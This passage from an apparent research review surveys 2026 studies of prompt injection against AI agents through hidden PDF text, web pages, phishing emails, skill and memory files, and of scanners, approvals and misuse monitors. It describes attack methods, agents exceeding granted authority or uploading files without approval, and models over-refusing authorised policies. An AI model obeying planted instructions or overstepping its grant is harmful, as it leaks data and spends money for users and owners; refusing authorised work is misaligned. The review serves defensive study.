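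It is uncertain how far these findings apply to current models. Probes need access to a model's internal activity, so Ye and colleagues could use them only on downloadable models, which had 20 billion to 120 billion parameters. For GPT-5 they had attack success rates but no measure of confusion. The attack also worked on other companies' models, succeeding 74% to 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2. All of these models now have successors. Ye and colleagues expect further training to teach models to spot this particular attack, so a low success rate today would not show whether the underlying confusion remained.

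### A sixth problem in a five-problem quiz

Most studies of injection use instructions that nobody should follow, such as orders to send out passwords. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, used a harmless one. He prepared two PDF versions of an algebra quiz, both showing the same five problems and an optional challenge. One version also contained a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation, which was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from the file.

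Howard gave each file to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both assistants answered only the visible problems in the first version, but in the second they also solved the hidden problem correctly. Claude noted that this problem wasn't on the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions, but it still solved the problem.

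The assistants did ignore other hidden text. Neither supplied a requested signature or visibly answered a question about which model it was. The experiment ran each assistant only once per version, so it can't establish a failure rate, but it does show that both resisted suspicious instructions while letting an ordinary one add to their work.

It is debatable whether the assistants did anything wrong. A teacher who asks for a complete answer sheet might want every problem in the file, and Claude told the reader where the extra one came from. The hierarchy doesn't clearly settle the question either. The five visible problems are also instructions inside a document, and the assistants were right to solve them because the user had asked for that. A rule against following anything in the file would have produced an empty answer sheet. The sixth problem looks aligned by the standard of Wallace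 and colleagues, since it serves the same goal as the request.

The assistants would have needed to know what the user took the assignment to be to decide whether the sixth problem belonged. A content classifier would not have helped, because the hidden problem was as harmless as the visible ones. The result here was only a few extra lines of algebra, but a purchasing agent that acted on the same kind of addition to its shopping list would spend someone's money, even if the added item was ordinary.

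### Attacks on web pages and in email

In 2026, security companies found injected instructions on real websites and in real emails, but published little evidence of how often they worked. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two web campaigns that the security firm Zscaler documented. One site posed as documentation for a programming library. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, with the payment going to the attacker. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one. In both campaigns, the attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find the pages.

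Zscaler then tested its own agent on the sites with 26 different models. Four of them made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank site to be legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model made this mistake when it could compare the fake site with the genuine one. The campaigns were real, but these successes happened in a sandbox. The $3 payment also shows how ordinary the requested action can be, since programmers often buy licences.

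Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a phishing campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The recipient saw what looked like internal correspondence with a protected attachment, while hidden text could lead the assistant to summarise the message as legitimate or urgent. The message came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters that rely on the sender's reputation.

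Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority action. Accounts departments make such changes routinely, and an employee might trust the item more because it appeared in the assistant's summary. The company did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's report gives no success rate.

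Researchers have shown that such attacks can work against real products. Mascellino's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (2026) reports that the security firm LayerX demonstrated an attack on several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes an earlier vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for the method, which suggests they expect to profit from it. These reports don't establish what share of real attacks succeed. Measuring that would require counting both the malicious pages that agents read and the times they followed the instructions in them.

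### How robust current models are

Developers' own tests show rapid improvement during 2026. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The Decoder reported results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, including a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Cross reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for robustness against indirect injection, which arrives through outside content, and 99.99% against direct injection, which comes from the user. The table shows the indirect score as a failure rate.

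| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
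| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection, OpenAI's figures | 2.87% |

The rates can't be compared across companies because the tests use different attacks and count attempts differently. Within Anthropic's range, however, there is a clear trend toward greater resistance. Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting injection during coding, computer use and browsing. In September, it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Later that month, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it included. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

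Independent work on a narrower task also found that most leading models resist hidden instructions. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions hidden in documents that AI models were grading. In about 40,000 trials, the instructions had a negligible effect on most frontier models. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception when a wordy instruction came at the beginning or in the middle of a longer paper, and older or smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were highly susceptible. The study covered only simple injections, and the grading models could not spend money or send files.

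With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate for scenarios of that kind could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. GPT-6 Sol's failure rate in OpenAI's test was 2.87%. If a malicious page of the kind in that test reached 10,000 agents that failed at the same rate, about 290 of them would obey it, and the attacker would not need to know in advance which ones.

The figures for Opus 4.6 also show why a single average can mislead. If each attempt in the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so attacks must have almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others. An attacker who can find the easy scenarios will succeed more often than average.

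All these rates also depend on how hard the testers try. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. *FrontierBreach*, a test by the AI security company PromptArmor, uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, though it has a commercial interest in showing the danger is real. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

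A model could achieve low attack success rates on a fixed test either by identifying where each instruction came from or by recognising the kinds of attack in the test. Ye and colleagues argue that relying on recognition has a drawback even when it works. An agent that can't tell its user's request from a stranger's can protect itself only by treating the requested action as suspicious, so it will also hesitate when the finance manager asks it to send the figures.

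## Skill files, memory files and tool descriptions

A model can reasonably be suspicious of instructions in a web page, because most pages aren't meant to instruct agents. It can't treat skill files the same way, because users install skills so that the agent will follow them. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference documents, that teaches an agent a particular job. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-INJECT*, give the example of a skill for editing presentations that includes, alongside design advice, an instruction to copy every changed file to a central server. This is a sensible backup routine if the user's company runs the server, but if a stranger runs it, the instruction leaks every presentation the agent edits.

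### What an agent loads and where it goes

The software around a model, called the harness, assembles the agent's standing context, much of it before the user types anything. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes two kinds of memory that load at the start of every conversation: instruction files that people write and notes that Claude writes for itself. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes load. According to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, users don't need to mention an instruction file, because Claude has already read it if it exists.

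Skills load in stages. At the start, the model receives only each skill's name and a short description. It reads the full instructions when it selects the skill for a task, and opens scripts or reference files when the instructions call for them. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor and OpenClaw all keep the descriptions in context and load the rest on demand, according to *Scan Before You Install* (2026). Tool descriptions also have to load early because the model needs them to choose a tool. A tool's developer can therefore use its description to influence a session in which the tool never runs.

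Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, mapped this process in 12 agents. They put random markers in files, settings and other possible sources, then looked for the markers in the requests each agent sent to its model. They verified 282 sources, an average of 23.5 per agent. About 65% entered under the system role, 21% under the user role and 11% under the tool role. Some of these sources, such as the names of files in the working folder, were never meant as guidance. The agents also assign different roles to similar files. A project's memory file gets the user role in Codex and Claude Code, but the system role in OpenClaw, Cline and four others.

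Li and colleagues describe each source as

S = (s, ρ, σ),

where s is the text, ρ is the role under which it enters, and σ is its scope: one session, one project, or everything the user does with the agent on that computer. The harness chooses ρ and σ largely by where it found the text. Nothing in the formula records who wrote it. If a stranger's line gets into a user's own memory file, it arrives with the same role and scope as the user's lines, and a model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly would give it the same weight.

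### When every line is an instruction

Many injection defences look for instructions in text that should contain only data. That search would flag nearly every line of a skill file, because skill files are meant to contain instructions. It is more useful to check whether the author may give this instruction for this task. For the backup line, that depends on who runs the server and what the company permits.

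Skill-Inject tests whether agents can use that information when they have it. It pairs injected instructions with ordinary tasks, in 202 combinations across 23 skills. Some instructions are plainly harmful, such as deleting the user's files or locking them for ransom. Others, like the backup line, are harmful only in some contexts. The researchers tested these with no policy, with a company policy that authorised the action, and with one that forbade it. A perfect agent would carry out all the authorised instructions and none of the forbidden ones. The table shows the share each model carried out.

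| Model | Plainly harmful | Context-dependent, no policy | Context-dependent, authorised | Context-dependent, forbidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
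| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% |

The difference between the last two columns measures how well a model used the policy. A perfect agent would score 100 percentage points, but the largest difference is 29.5, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Gemini 3 Flash carried out most instructions of both kinds. Opus 4.5 refused nearly all of them, and in one response it called the authorising policy itself an attempted injection. The wording may have encouraged that, since the policies ended with a demand to comply and the researchers had not tried to make them sound innocuous. Still, a model that distrusts its administrator's policy can't use it to tell which server is safe.

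Text in the skill's description was especially influential. With the forbidding policy in force, adding one sentence to the description raised the average success rate for three models from 26.1% to 43.7%. All the models in the table now have successors. Newer models do much better in tests of injection through web pages and email, but those tests don't show whether the models can tell an authorised backup from a forbidden one.

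### Memory that outlasts the session

A harmful line in a memory file can affect many sessions. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted such lines in the files of a fictional software engineer and then gave agents ordinary tasks. Their attacker controls one memory file but not the model, the harness or the user's request. The study does not specify how the line got there, but users could plausibly introduce it by copying configuration files from public repositories and adopting every instruction in them.

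The researchers put each rule in the file where it would look most natural. A rule that exposed a private key went into a file that loads automatically. A rule to install an outdated package with known security flaws went into a file of coding preferences, and a rule to recommend a particular credit card went into a file about general behaviour. The agent reads the last two files only if it follows a reference to them. The table shows how often each attack succeeded in ten trials.

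| Agent and model | Exposed the key | Installed the package | Recommended the card |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Ten trials give only a rough estimate. A result of 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as about 26%, and when the researchers ran the key attack on Haiku again, it succeeded 60% of the time in the first session. Each column also pairs a different goal with a different file, so the figures can't show which file is most dangerous.

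The two stronger models never exposed the key, and exposing it would be a mistake in almost any project. They usually did install the package, perhaps because programmers often have good reasons to require an old version. The credit card rule could easily have been the user's own preference. Opus noticed that it contradicted a rule in another file about staying neutral between brands, and that it concerned finance but was in a file about general behaviour. Opus had to infer from such clues who had added the rule, because there was no record of it.

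In a longer test, the researchers put an unrelated session between two sessions with similar tasks and checked whether the planted line remained at the end. Opus 4.7 never exposed the key or recommended the card, but the key rule remained in all ten runs and the card rule in nine. In the researchers' example, the model warned the user about the card rule and offered to delete it. Asking before deleting protects users from losing real preferences, but it leaves the line in place for a later session, which may use a weaker model. GPT-5.2 obeyed the key rule in three of ten first sessions, but the rule was gone by the end of every run.

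Removing the line may not be enough. Haiku exposed the key 60% of the time in the first coding session and 100% of the time in the second. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to Haiku treating the code left in the project from the first session as an existing convention.

### How text moves to a more trusted place

GPT-5.2's score of 0% for the package understates its failure. The model didn't run the installation, but in one documented case it copied the attacker's instruction from the preferences file into the main memory file, which is more trusted and loads in every session. The instruction had asked only for an installation. The model then directed the user to install the package.

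Li and colleagues use the term context privilege escalation for cases where text moves from source j to source k with its content largely unchanged, but gains a higher role (ρⱼ < ρₖ), a wider scope (σⱼ < σₖ) or both. For example, a web page normally enters as tool output and disappears when the session ends. If the agent saves a sentence from the page as a note, it can return in later sessions as guidance.

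The researchers identified and tested 1,761 possible routes of this kind across the 12 agents. In the first session, a less trusted source contained an instruction to copy some text to a more trusted one. They then removed the original and started a second session with an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the copied text loaded from its new location on 1,315 routes and changed the agent's behaviour on 1,034.

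Gadgil and colleagues had less success using outside content to make agents overwrite their own memory, and reported that such attacks "do not trivially succeed". The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues tested with harmless instructions, such as adding a tag to a response, and many of their routes began in places other than web pages. Their count therefore shows how many routes are open, not how often a malicious website would succeed. The developers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have since released versions that mitigate the problem.

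Li and colleagues also want developers to publish a context manifest, a list of every source an agent loads and each source's role and scope. The manifest would help defenders find the routes, but it would not show who had written a particular line.

### Scanning skills before they load

The most common remedy is to scan a skill before the agent can use it. In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that searches for 530 suspicious patterns, such as references to stored passwords, then sends the matching passages to a language model, which makes the decision. They tested it on 1,500 real skills labelled harmless and 150 handmade malicious ones. The patterns alone caught 90.0% of the malicious skills but also flagged 27.1% of the harmless ones. Adding the language model lowered these rates to 76.9% and 1.13%. Most false alarms involved encoded data in ordinary documentation.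 The test assumed attackers who didn't know about the scanner, so it provides little evidence of how well the scanner would work against attackers who adapt to it.

The share of a scanner's flags that are correct depends on how common malicious skills are, and estimates of that vary widely. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, cite an earlier survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. On that collection, a scanner with SkillGate's error rates would flag about 121 malicious skills and 1,110 harmless ones, so about one flag in ten would be correct. When Yang, Ying and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills, they confirmed malicious intent in only 95. The SkillGate researchers, however, cite reports that about a fifth of the skills on ClawHub, a public hub for OpenClaw, were malicious in February 2026. At that rate, nearly all of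 SkillGate's flags would be correct.

Yang, Ying and colleagues also compared six other scanners. The best of them missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. The best one that a hub uses missed 4.9% and wrongly flagged 17.8%. Another scanner displays a warning against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub, so users will probably learn to ignore it.

Scanners raised many false alarms because they flagged sensitive operations without checking whether the skill needed them. A skill for managing cloud servers has to use credentials, for example. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) also notes that legitimate programming often involves credentials, downloads and outside services. A scanner can get some of the missing context by comparing each operation with the skill's stated purpose. When Yang, Ying and colleagues revised one scanner's instructions to address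 the errors they had found, its combined score for precision and recall improved in eight of nine settings.

A hub's scanner still can't determine which company will install the backup skill or who runs the server. The comparison of scanners also left out skills of uncertain intent, where these facts matter most. Schmotz and colleagues tested whether such context changes a reviewer's decision. They first asked seven models whether they would recommend a skill, and the models recommended between 88% and 99% of clean skills and between 4% and 35% of skills with an injected instruction. The researchers then told the models that company policy authorised the instruction. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 still rejected every one of these skills, and GPT-5.2-Codex recommended only 4.4%, so these models would probably reject a company's own backup skill even if told it was authorised.

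Scanning skills one at a time also misses harmful combinations. *Scan Before You Install* points out that these can arise when an agent passes files between several skills.

### Denying skill files authority

A developer can tell the agent that no skill has authority, instead of inspecting each skill. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI*, tested this against skills whose instructions lead the agent to rewrite the skill's own code. They told the agent in the system prompt that skill files were third-party documentation and never a source of authority. The average attack success rate fell from 41.6% to 21.4%.

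The policy assumes that every skill comes from an outsider, which is wrong for a company that distributes its own procedures as skills. An agent that followed the policy strictly would have no reason to make the company's backups unless the user also asked for them. The policy could exempt the company's own skills, but the agent would then need a reliable way to recognise them.

A second defence by Chen and colleagues worked much better. They made the skill folders read-only and blocked attempts to copy the code elsewhere, which reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. All 300 harmless skills in the test still completed their tasks. Among 15,067 skills, the researchers found only 11 whose instructions required the agent to change the code, mostly to fill in settings. The defence works because it removes a permission that legitimate skills rarely need, so nobody has to judge the author's intent.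 It would not stop the backup line, which relies on permission to send files, because many useful skills need that permission.

Anthropic's documentation makes a similar distinction for memory files, which Claude treats as "context, not enforced configuration". For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a program that runs before a tool call and can block it regardless of what the model decides.

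### Signatures and reviews

Signatures help show who wrote a skill. The author signs it with a cryptographic key, and the user's software checks that nobody has changed the files since. *SoK* (2026) recommends combining signatures with audits of any other software the skill depends on, and with monitoring after installation. It also advises users to stay on a fixed version, so that a compromised update doesn't reach everyone automatically. This also stops security fixes from arriving automatically.

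*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) points out that a signature ties a skill to a name but guarantees nothing about its behaviour. For the backup line, a signature from an unknown developer would therefore settle very little, though one from the company's IT department would settle most of the question. The paper proposes four levels of verification. At the lowest, a person must approve every irreversible action. At the next, a trusted reviewer has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within a declared list of permissions, so only irreversible actions outside the list need approval. The higher levels require adversarial tests or formal proof.

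*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) mentions that even a well-run system is at risk from stolen signing keys and insiders who sign a harmful skill, although an insider would at least leave signed evidence. Review is also slow, and SkillsMP, one of the hubs, indexes more than four million skill files. Independent authors without access to a trusted reviewer would stay at the lowest level however good their work was. In March 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* still listed a signing protocol for skills as future work.

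Signatures work less well for memory files, because the agent keeps changing those files. Gadgil and colleagues recommend having someone review changes to the most influential files, and letting less trusted files supply facts but not override rules. Labelling each piece of text by how far it can be trusted would be one way to enforce that separation.

### Human approval

A person at the company can often find out who runs the backup server, so asking for approval can supply the missing authorisation. But one approval can cover more than the person intended. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, added a backup instruction to a presentation skill and asked Claude Code to edit a slide. When Claude Code requested permission to run the editing commands, they chose the option not to be asked again.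 It then uploaded the presentation to an outside server without asking, and its summary described the upload as a backup. They had agreed to the editing, but the software applied the permission to a similar command with a different effect.

Asking for approval of every command would prevent this but would interrupt people constantly. People who let agents work unattended would lose much of the benefit, and others might start approving requests without reading them. *SkillScreen* (2026) reduces the number of questions by sending people only the skills that a scanner rates as risky, but it then depends on the scanner to detect the backup line. The fictional engineer in *Bad Memory* had gone further and told the assistant never to ask before routine updates to its memory. An approval limited to editing slides would have stopped the upload in the Claude Code experiment without a question about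 every edit.

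## Judging an agent's actions against what was authorised

An approval can cover editing slides but not uploading them only if something compares each command with what the user allowed. Li and Zhao base their definition of a safe agent on that comparison. They write A for the authority the user granted and auth(a) for the authority that an action a uses. The action is over-privileged when

auth(a) ⊈ A,

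which means that it uses some authority outside the grant, such as permission to send files to an outside server when the user agreed only to the editing.

### Three tests for an action

Li and Zhao call an action aligned if it accomplishes what the user wanted (competence), stays within A (restraint), and does not carry out an attacker's instruction (resistance). The attacker may be the user or someone who planted text in a tool result.

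Their example of an agent that can delete accounts shows why they keep the tests separate. Suppose a manager asks the agent to summarise the day's support tickets, and one ticket asks it to delete a particular user's account as a product test. The agent might respond in any of these ways:

| Response | Competence | Restraint | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the tickets and deletes the account | Pass | Fail | Fail |
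| Refuses the whole job | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Summarises the tickets after opening every customer's full record | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Summarises the tickets and opens nothing else | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A refusal score depends only on whether the agent refused and whether someone had labelled the input harmful. With this input labelled harmful, the agent that refused the whole job would get full marks. The last two responses would score the same, because the agent refused in neither. Li and Zhao prove that refusal scores cannot detect restraint, essentially because auth(a) is not an input to the score.

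AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, doesn't rely on refusals to test agents. It records separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out an injected one. These results roughly measure competence and resistance to injection, but neither would show that the agent had opened every customer's record.

### Where the 78% deletion rate comes from

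Li and Zhao also claim that training a model to resist attacks can make it less safe. They say an ordinary model refused to delete the account, while a model with defence training deleted it, and did so "78% of the time across such attacks". That figure comes from their earlier study, *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), where it covers only how often one small model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained with a defence called StruQ, complied with attacks that used an innocent-sounding pretext. The deletion was a single illustrative example, in which the request was given on its own rather than inside retrieved content.

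The researchers had also chosen the attacks because defences failed on them. Of the 289 attacks in the set, 160 were ones that an undefended model had refused but a defended one had carried out, and the other 129 had got past several defences. The undefended Llama complied with only 22% of the attacks that used a pretext, but a set chosen this way would make almost any defence look worse than none. Li and Zhao acknowledge that they designed the set to show what kinds of failure occur, not how often. The StruQ model's compliance rates are also hard to reconcile. They were 78%, 86% and 68% for the three categories of attack but 62.6% overall, which is lower than all three.

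*The Autonomy Tax* has better evidence that defence training can damage an agent's ordinary work. A second defence, SecAlign, reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 86.6% to 63.9% for Llama 3 and from 50.5% to 1.0% for Mistral 7B. Many of these failures came at the first step, before the agent had read any outside text. In one case, the agent denied having file tools that its instructions listed.

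The damage varied widely, however. The StruQ version of Llama 3 produced a valid first action in only 22.7% of tasks but still completed 80.4% of them. Meta SecAlign, Meta's own model built with the second method, completed 85.6%, almost as many as the undefended Llama 3. Li and Zhao later reported timeouts rising from 13% to as high as 99%, but the 13% is for undefended Llama and the 99% is for defended Mistral, which timed out on 49.5% of tasks even without a defence.

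### Missing information or ignored limits

Li and Zhao draw a much larger conclusion from this evidence, which is that developers cannot train action safety into a model at all. They argue that the text the model reads contains neither the user's intent nor the granted authority, so training can teach only surface patterns that happen to accompany attacks.

This holds when nobody has written down what the agent is authorised to do and nothing in the conversation implies it. But a system prompt can state this, and an ordinary request implies much of it. For example, someone who asks for a summary of the morning's email hasn't asked the assistant to send anything. Even the undefended Llama in the deletion case could reason about authority. It refused because it had no evidence that it was in a test environment or that the user had permission to delete accounts.

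Li and Zhao's evidence about agents in ordinary use supports the same conclusion. With others, they built *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with no attacker. It covers email, online shopping and file management, with 20 skills and about 60 tools in each field. The skills and tools have five levels of privilege, from viewing data to bulk or administrative control, which the models do not see. Many requests can be met with either a narrow option or a broader one that is easier to use.

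In the first stage, ten models each chose a skill for 600 requests. They chose one broader than necessary, or gave no usable answer, between 35.5% and 52.7% of the time. In the second stage, the researchers assigned the skill and gave the model its full instructions, including what it was not allowed to do. The model then chose tools for 1,543 requests, and the failure rate was between 45.2% and 66.6%. The rate rose to between 75.0% and 97.8% when a broader tool required fewer details, such as a folder name.

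Li and Zhao cite this benchmark as evidence that models exceed their authority because it is "not represented in their input". But in the second stage, the input included the limits on their authority. Li and colleagues conclude that the models had the information they needed and treated it as advice.

The benchmark probably also overstates how often models overreach. The second stage counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privilege, even a harmless read-only one. In the first stage, the researchers did not tell the models to prefer the narrowest skill, so the results reflect their default behaviour rather than what they can do when asked. The failure rate in that stage was only 3.3% to 16.7% when the request made the necessary authority fairly explicit.

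Two other figures that Li and Zhao take from the benchmark need qualifying. They report that models choose the minimum privilege from start to finish in under 15% of requests, but nobody ran the two stages together, and the best figure, 14.3%, is the product of one model's scores on separate sets of requests. They also report that models abstain in under 1.5% of cases and otherwise err toward more authority. This holds for six of the ten models in the second stage, but GPT-5.4 gave no usable answer 22.8% of the time.

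Other results suggest that models can learn to respect limits, but not reliably. Training on the instruction hierarchy has made models more resistant to injection. In the Skill-Inject tests, company policy influenced most models, though far less than it should have.

Li and Zhao also base an argument on Meta SecAlign, a model with a separate role for untrusted text. They object that a developer would have to identify attacks before labelling them. But an application already knows which text came from a tool, so it can label all of it without judging whether any is an attack. They also report that the model refused 68.0% of attacks, compared with 79.6% for an undefended model. In that test, however, they had put the attacks under the user role. When they used the role for untrusted text, the model refused 79.6%, the same as the undefended one.

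Checking an agent's actions outside the model is useful because the checker can apply a written grant every time, while a model that has read the same grant may still choose a broader tool than the grant allows. The checker needs the grant in writing too, and anything written for the checker could also go into the model's prompt, so the case for outside checking doesn't depend on the model lacking information.

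### One action, two owners

The right grant differs from one organisation to another. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, study harm to the owner, which they define as the party that deploys an agent, gives it access and answers for what it does. Their central point is that for some action c there are two owners, O₁ and O₂, such that

Harmful(c, O₁) is true and Harmful(c, O₂) is false.

Forwarding an email to an outside address can be harmless or a leak, depending on whether the company treats that address as a trusted contact. A safeguard needs information about which resources belong to the owner, whom the owner trusts with each of them, and which actions the owner allows without confirmation.

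Zhang and Jiang state as a proposition that a classifier without these facts will miss some harm. This is not strictly true, because a classifier that blocked the email for everybody would miss no harm, but it would stop legitimate work at the company that trusts the address.

The owner's permission also limits what a user can grant. Li and Zhao define A as what the user granted, but employees can't pass on authority that their company never gave them. In a workplace, an action has to fall within both the user's request and the owner's rules. If a finance manager sincerely asked an assistant to send payroll records to a personal account, complying would satisfy the manager but harm the company.

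This kind of harm can occur without an attacker. Zhang and Jiang cite a March 2026 incident in which an AI agent at Meta posted to an internal forum without authorisation and exposed operational data for two hours.

### Asking a monitor about the agent's action

To prevent damage, a monitor must find the unauthorised action among dozens of messages before the action takes effect. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 traces (records of an agent's messages and tool calls). The traces cover decomposition attacks and prompt injection.

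The researchers built the decomposition traces by adding an agent's replies and tool calls to the divided tasks in DecomposedHarm. There are 582 harmful traces, 583 harmless ones and another 582 harmful ones with unrelated requests mixed in. The 2,828 injection traces start from AgentDojo runs in which the agent has just read a planted instruction. The agent obeys the instruction in 1,881 traces. In the other 947, which count as harmless, it rejects the instruction and finishes the user's task. The remaining 1,644 traces begin like harmful decomposition traces but end with the agent refusing.

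Pramod and colleagues then marked a harm window in each harmful trace. Let E be the message in which the agent first commits to a harmful action, and X the tool call that carries out the attacker's overall goal. The window is

W = [E, X].

In one 72-message trace, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls within the window from message 25 to message 68. The draft is outside the window because drafting alone harms nobody.

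Each monitor had to flag no more than 10% of harmless traces. The table shows four of the monitors, all running on Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: first flag in window | Injection: AUC | Injection: first flag in window |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent's current message | Agent's action | 0.904 | 33.4% | 0.921 | 62.4% |
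| Whole conversation so far | Combined intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 16.6% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| Whole conversation so far | Agent's current action | 0.952 | 43.3% | 0.985 | 94.9% |
| Quotations that another model selects | Agent's suspiciousness | 0.953 | 49.5% | 0.990 | 90.0% |

The second and third monitors are given the same conversation. Changing the question from the content of the tasks to the agent's latest action barely reduces performance on decomposition, and it raises performance on injection from near chance to nearly perfect.

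The content monitor fails because every injection trace contains the planted instruction, including the harmless ones. Harmful and harmless traces differ in what the agent did after encountering that instruction, but the conversation contains malicious intent whether or not the agent obeyed. The monitor gave 63% of the harmless traces its maximum score, so no threshold could keep false positives below 10%.

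This result depends on counting an ignored injection as harmless. A security team might want to know about a malicious page even if the agent ignored it. But if a service stopped the agent every time it encountered an injection, anyone could halt the agent by planting a sentence on a page it was likely to read.

The same pattern appeared with other models. On injection, asking about the action gave an AUC of 0.992 with Qwen3.6 and 0.976 with GPT-5.6 Luna, while asking about the tasks gave 0.685 and 0.610. Two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, did well on decomposition but scored only about 0.80 and 0.63 on injection. Their lists of harmful content have no category for an agent following an instruction its user never gave.

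These monitors judged how malicious an action was, not whether anyone had authorised it. They could infer some of what was authorised from the user's request, which was enough to detect an agent abandoning that request to follow a stranger's. The benchmark has no examples of the less obvious failure in FORTIS, where an agent does the right task with more access than it needs, so a high score on the benchmark doesn't show that a monitor would catch that failure.

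### Why the flags come too early

Even the best monitor in the table raised its first flag inside the window in only 49.5% of the decomposition traces, and that figure is generous because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the test traces. When they instead fixed the threshold in advance using separate harmless traces, the figure fell to 37.8%. For the monitor that judged the current action in context, it fell from 43.3% to 21.4%.

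Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early. An injection has a clear turning point, when the agent drops the user's task for the attacker's, and the typical window is only two messages long. In a decomposition attack, suspicion builds over many steps, so a monitor may reach its threshold while the agent is still preparing. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message, which they had deliberately excluded from their labels. Two were on steps that were already harmful, where the label was a little late, and only one was a plain mistake.

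The content monitor was also at a disadvantage because it often flagged the user's request immediately before the agent's first harmful commitment. Such a flag could never count, since the window starts with the agent's message. When the researchers used only the monitor's scores for the agent's messages, its share rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

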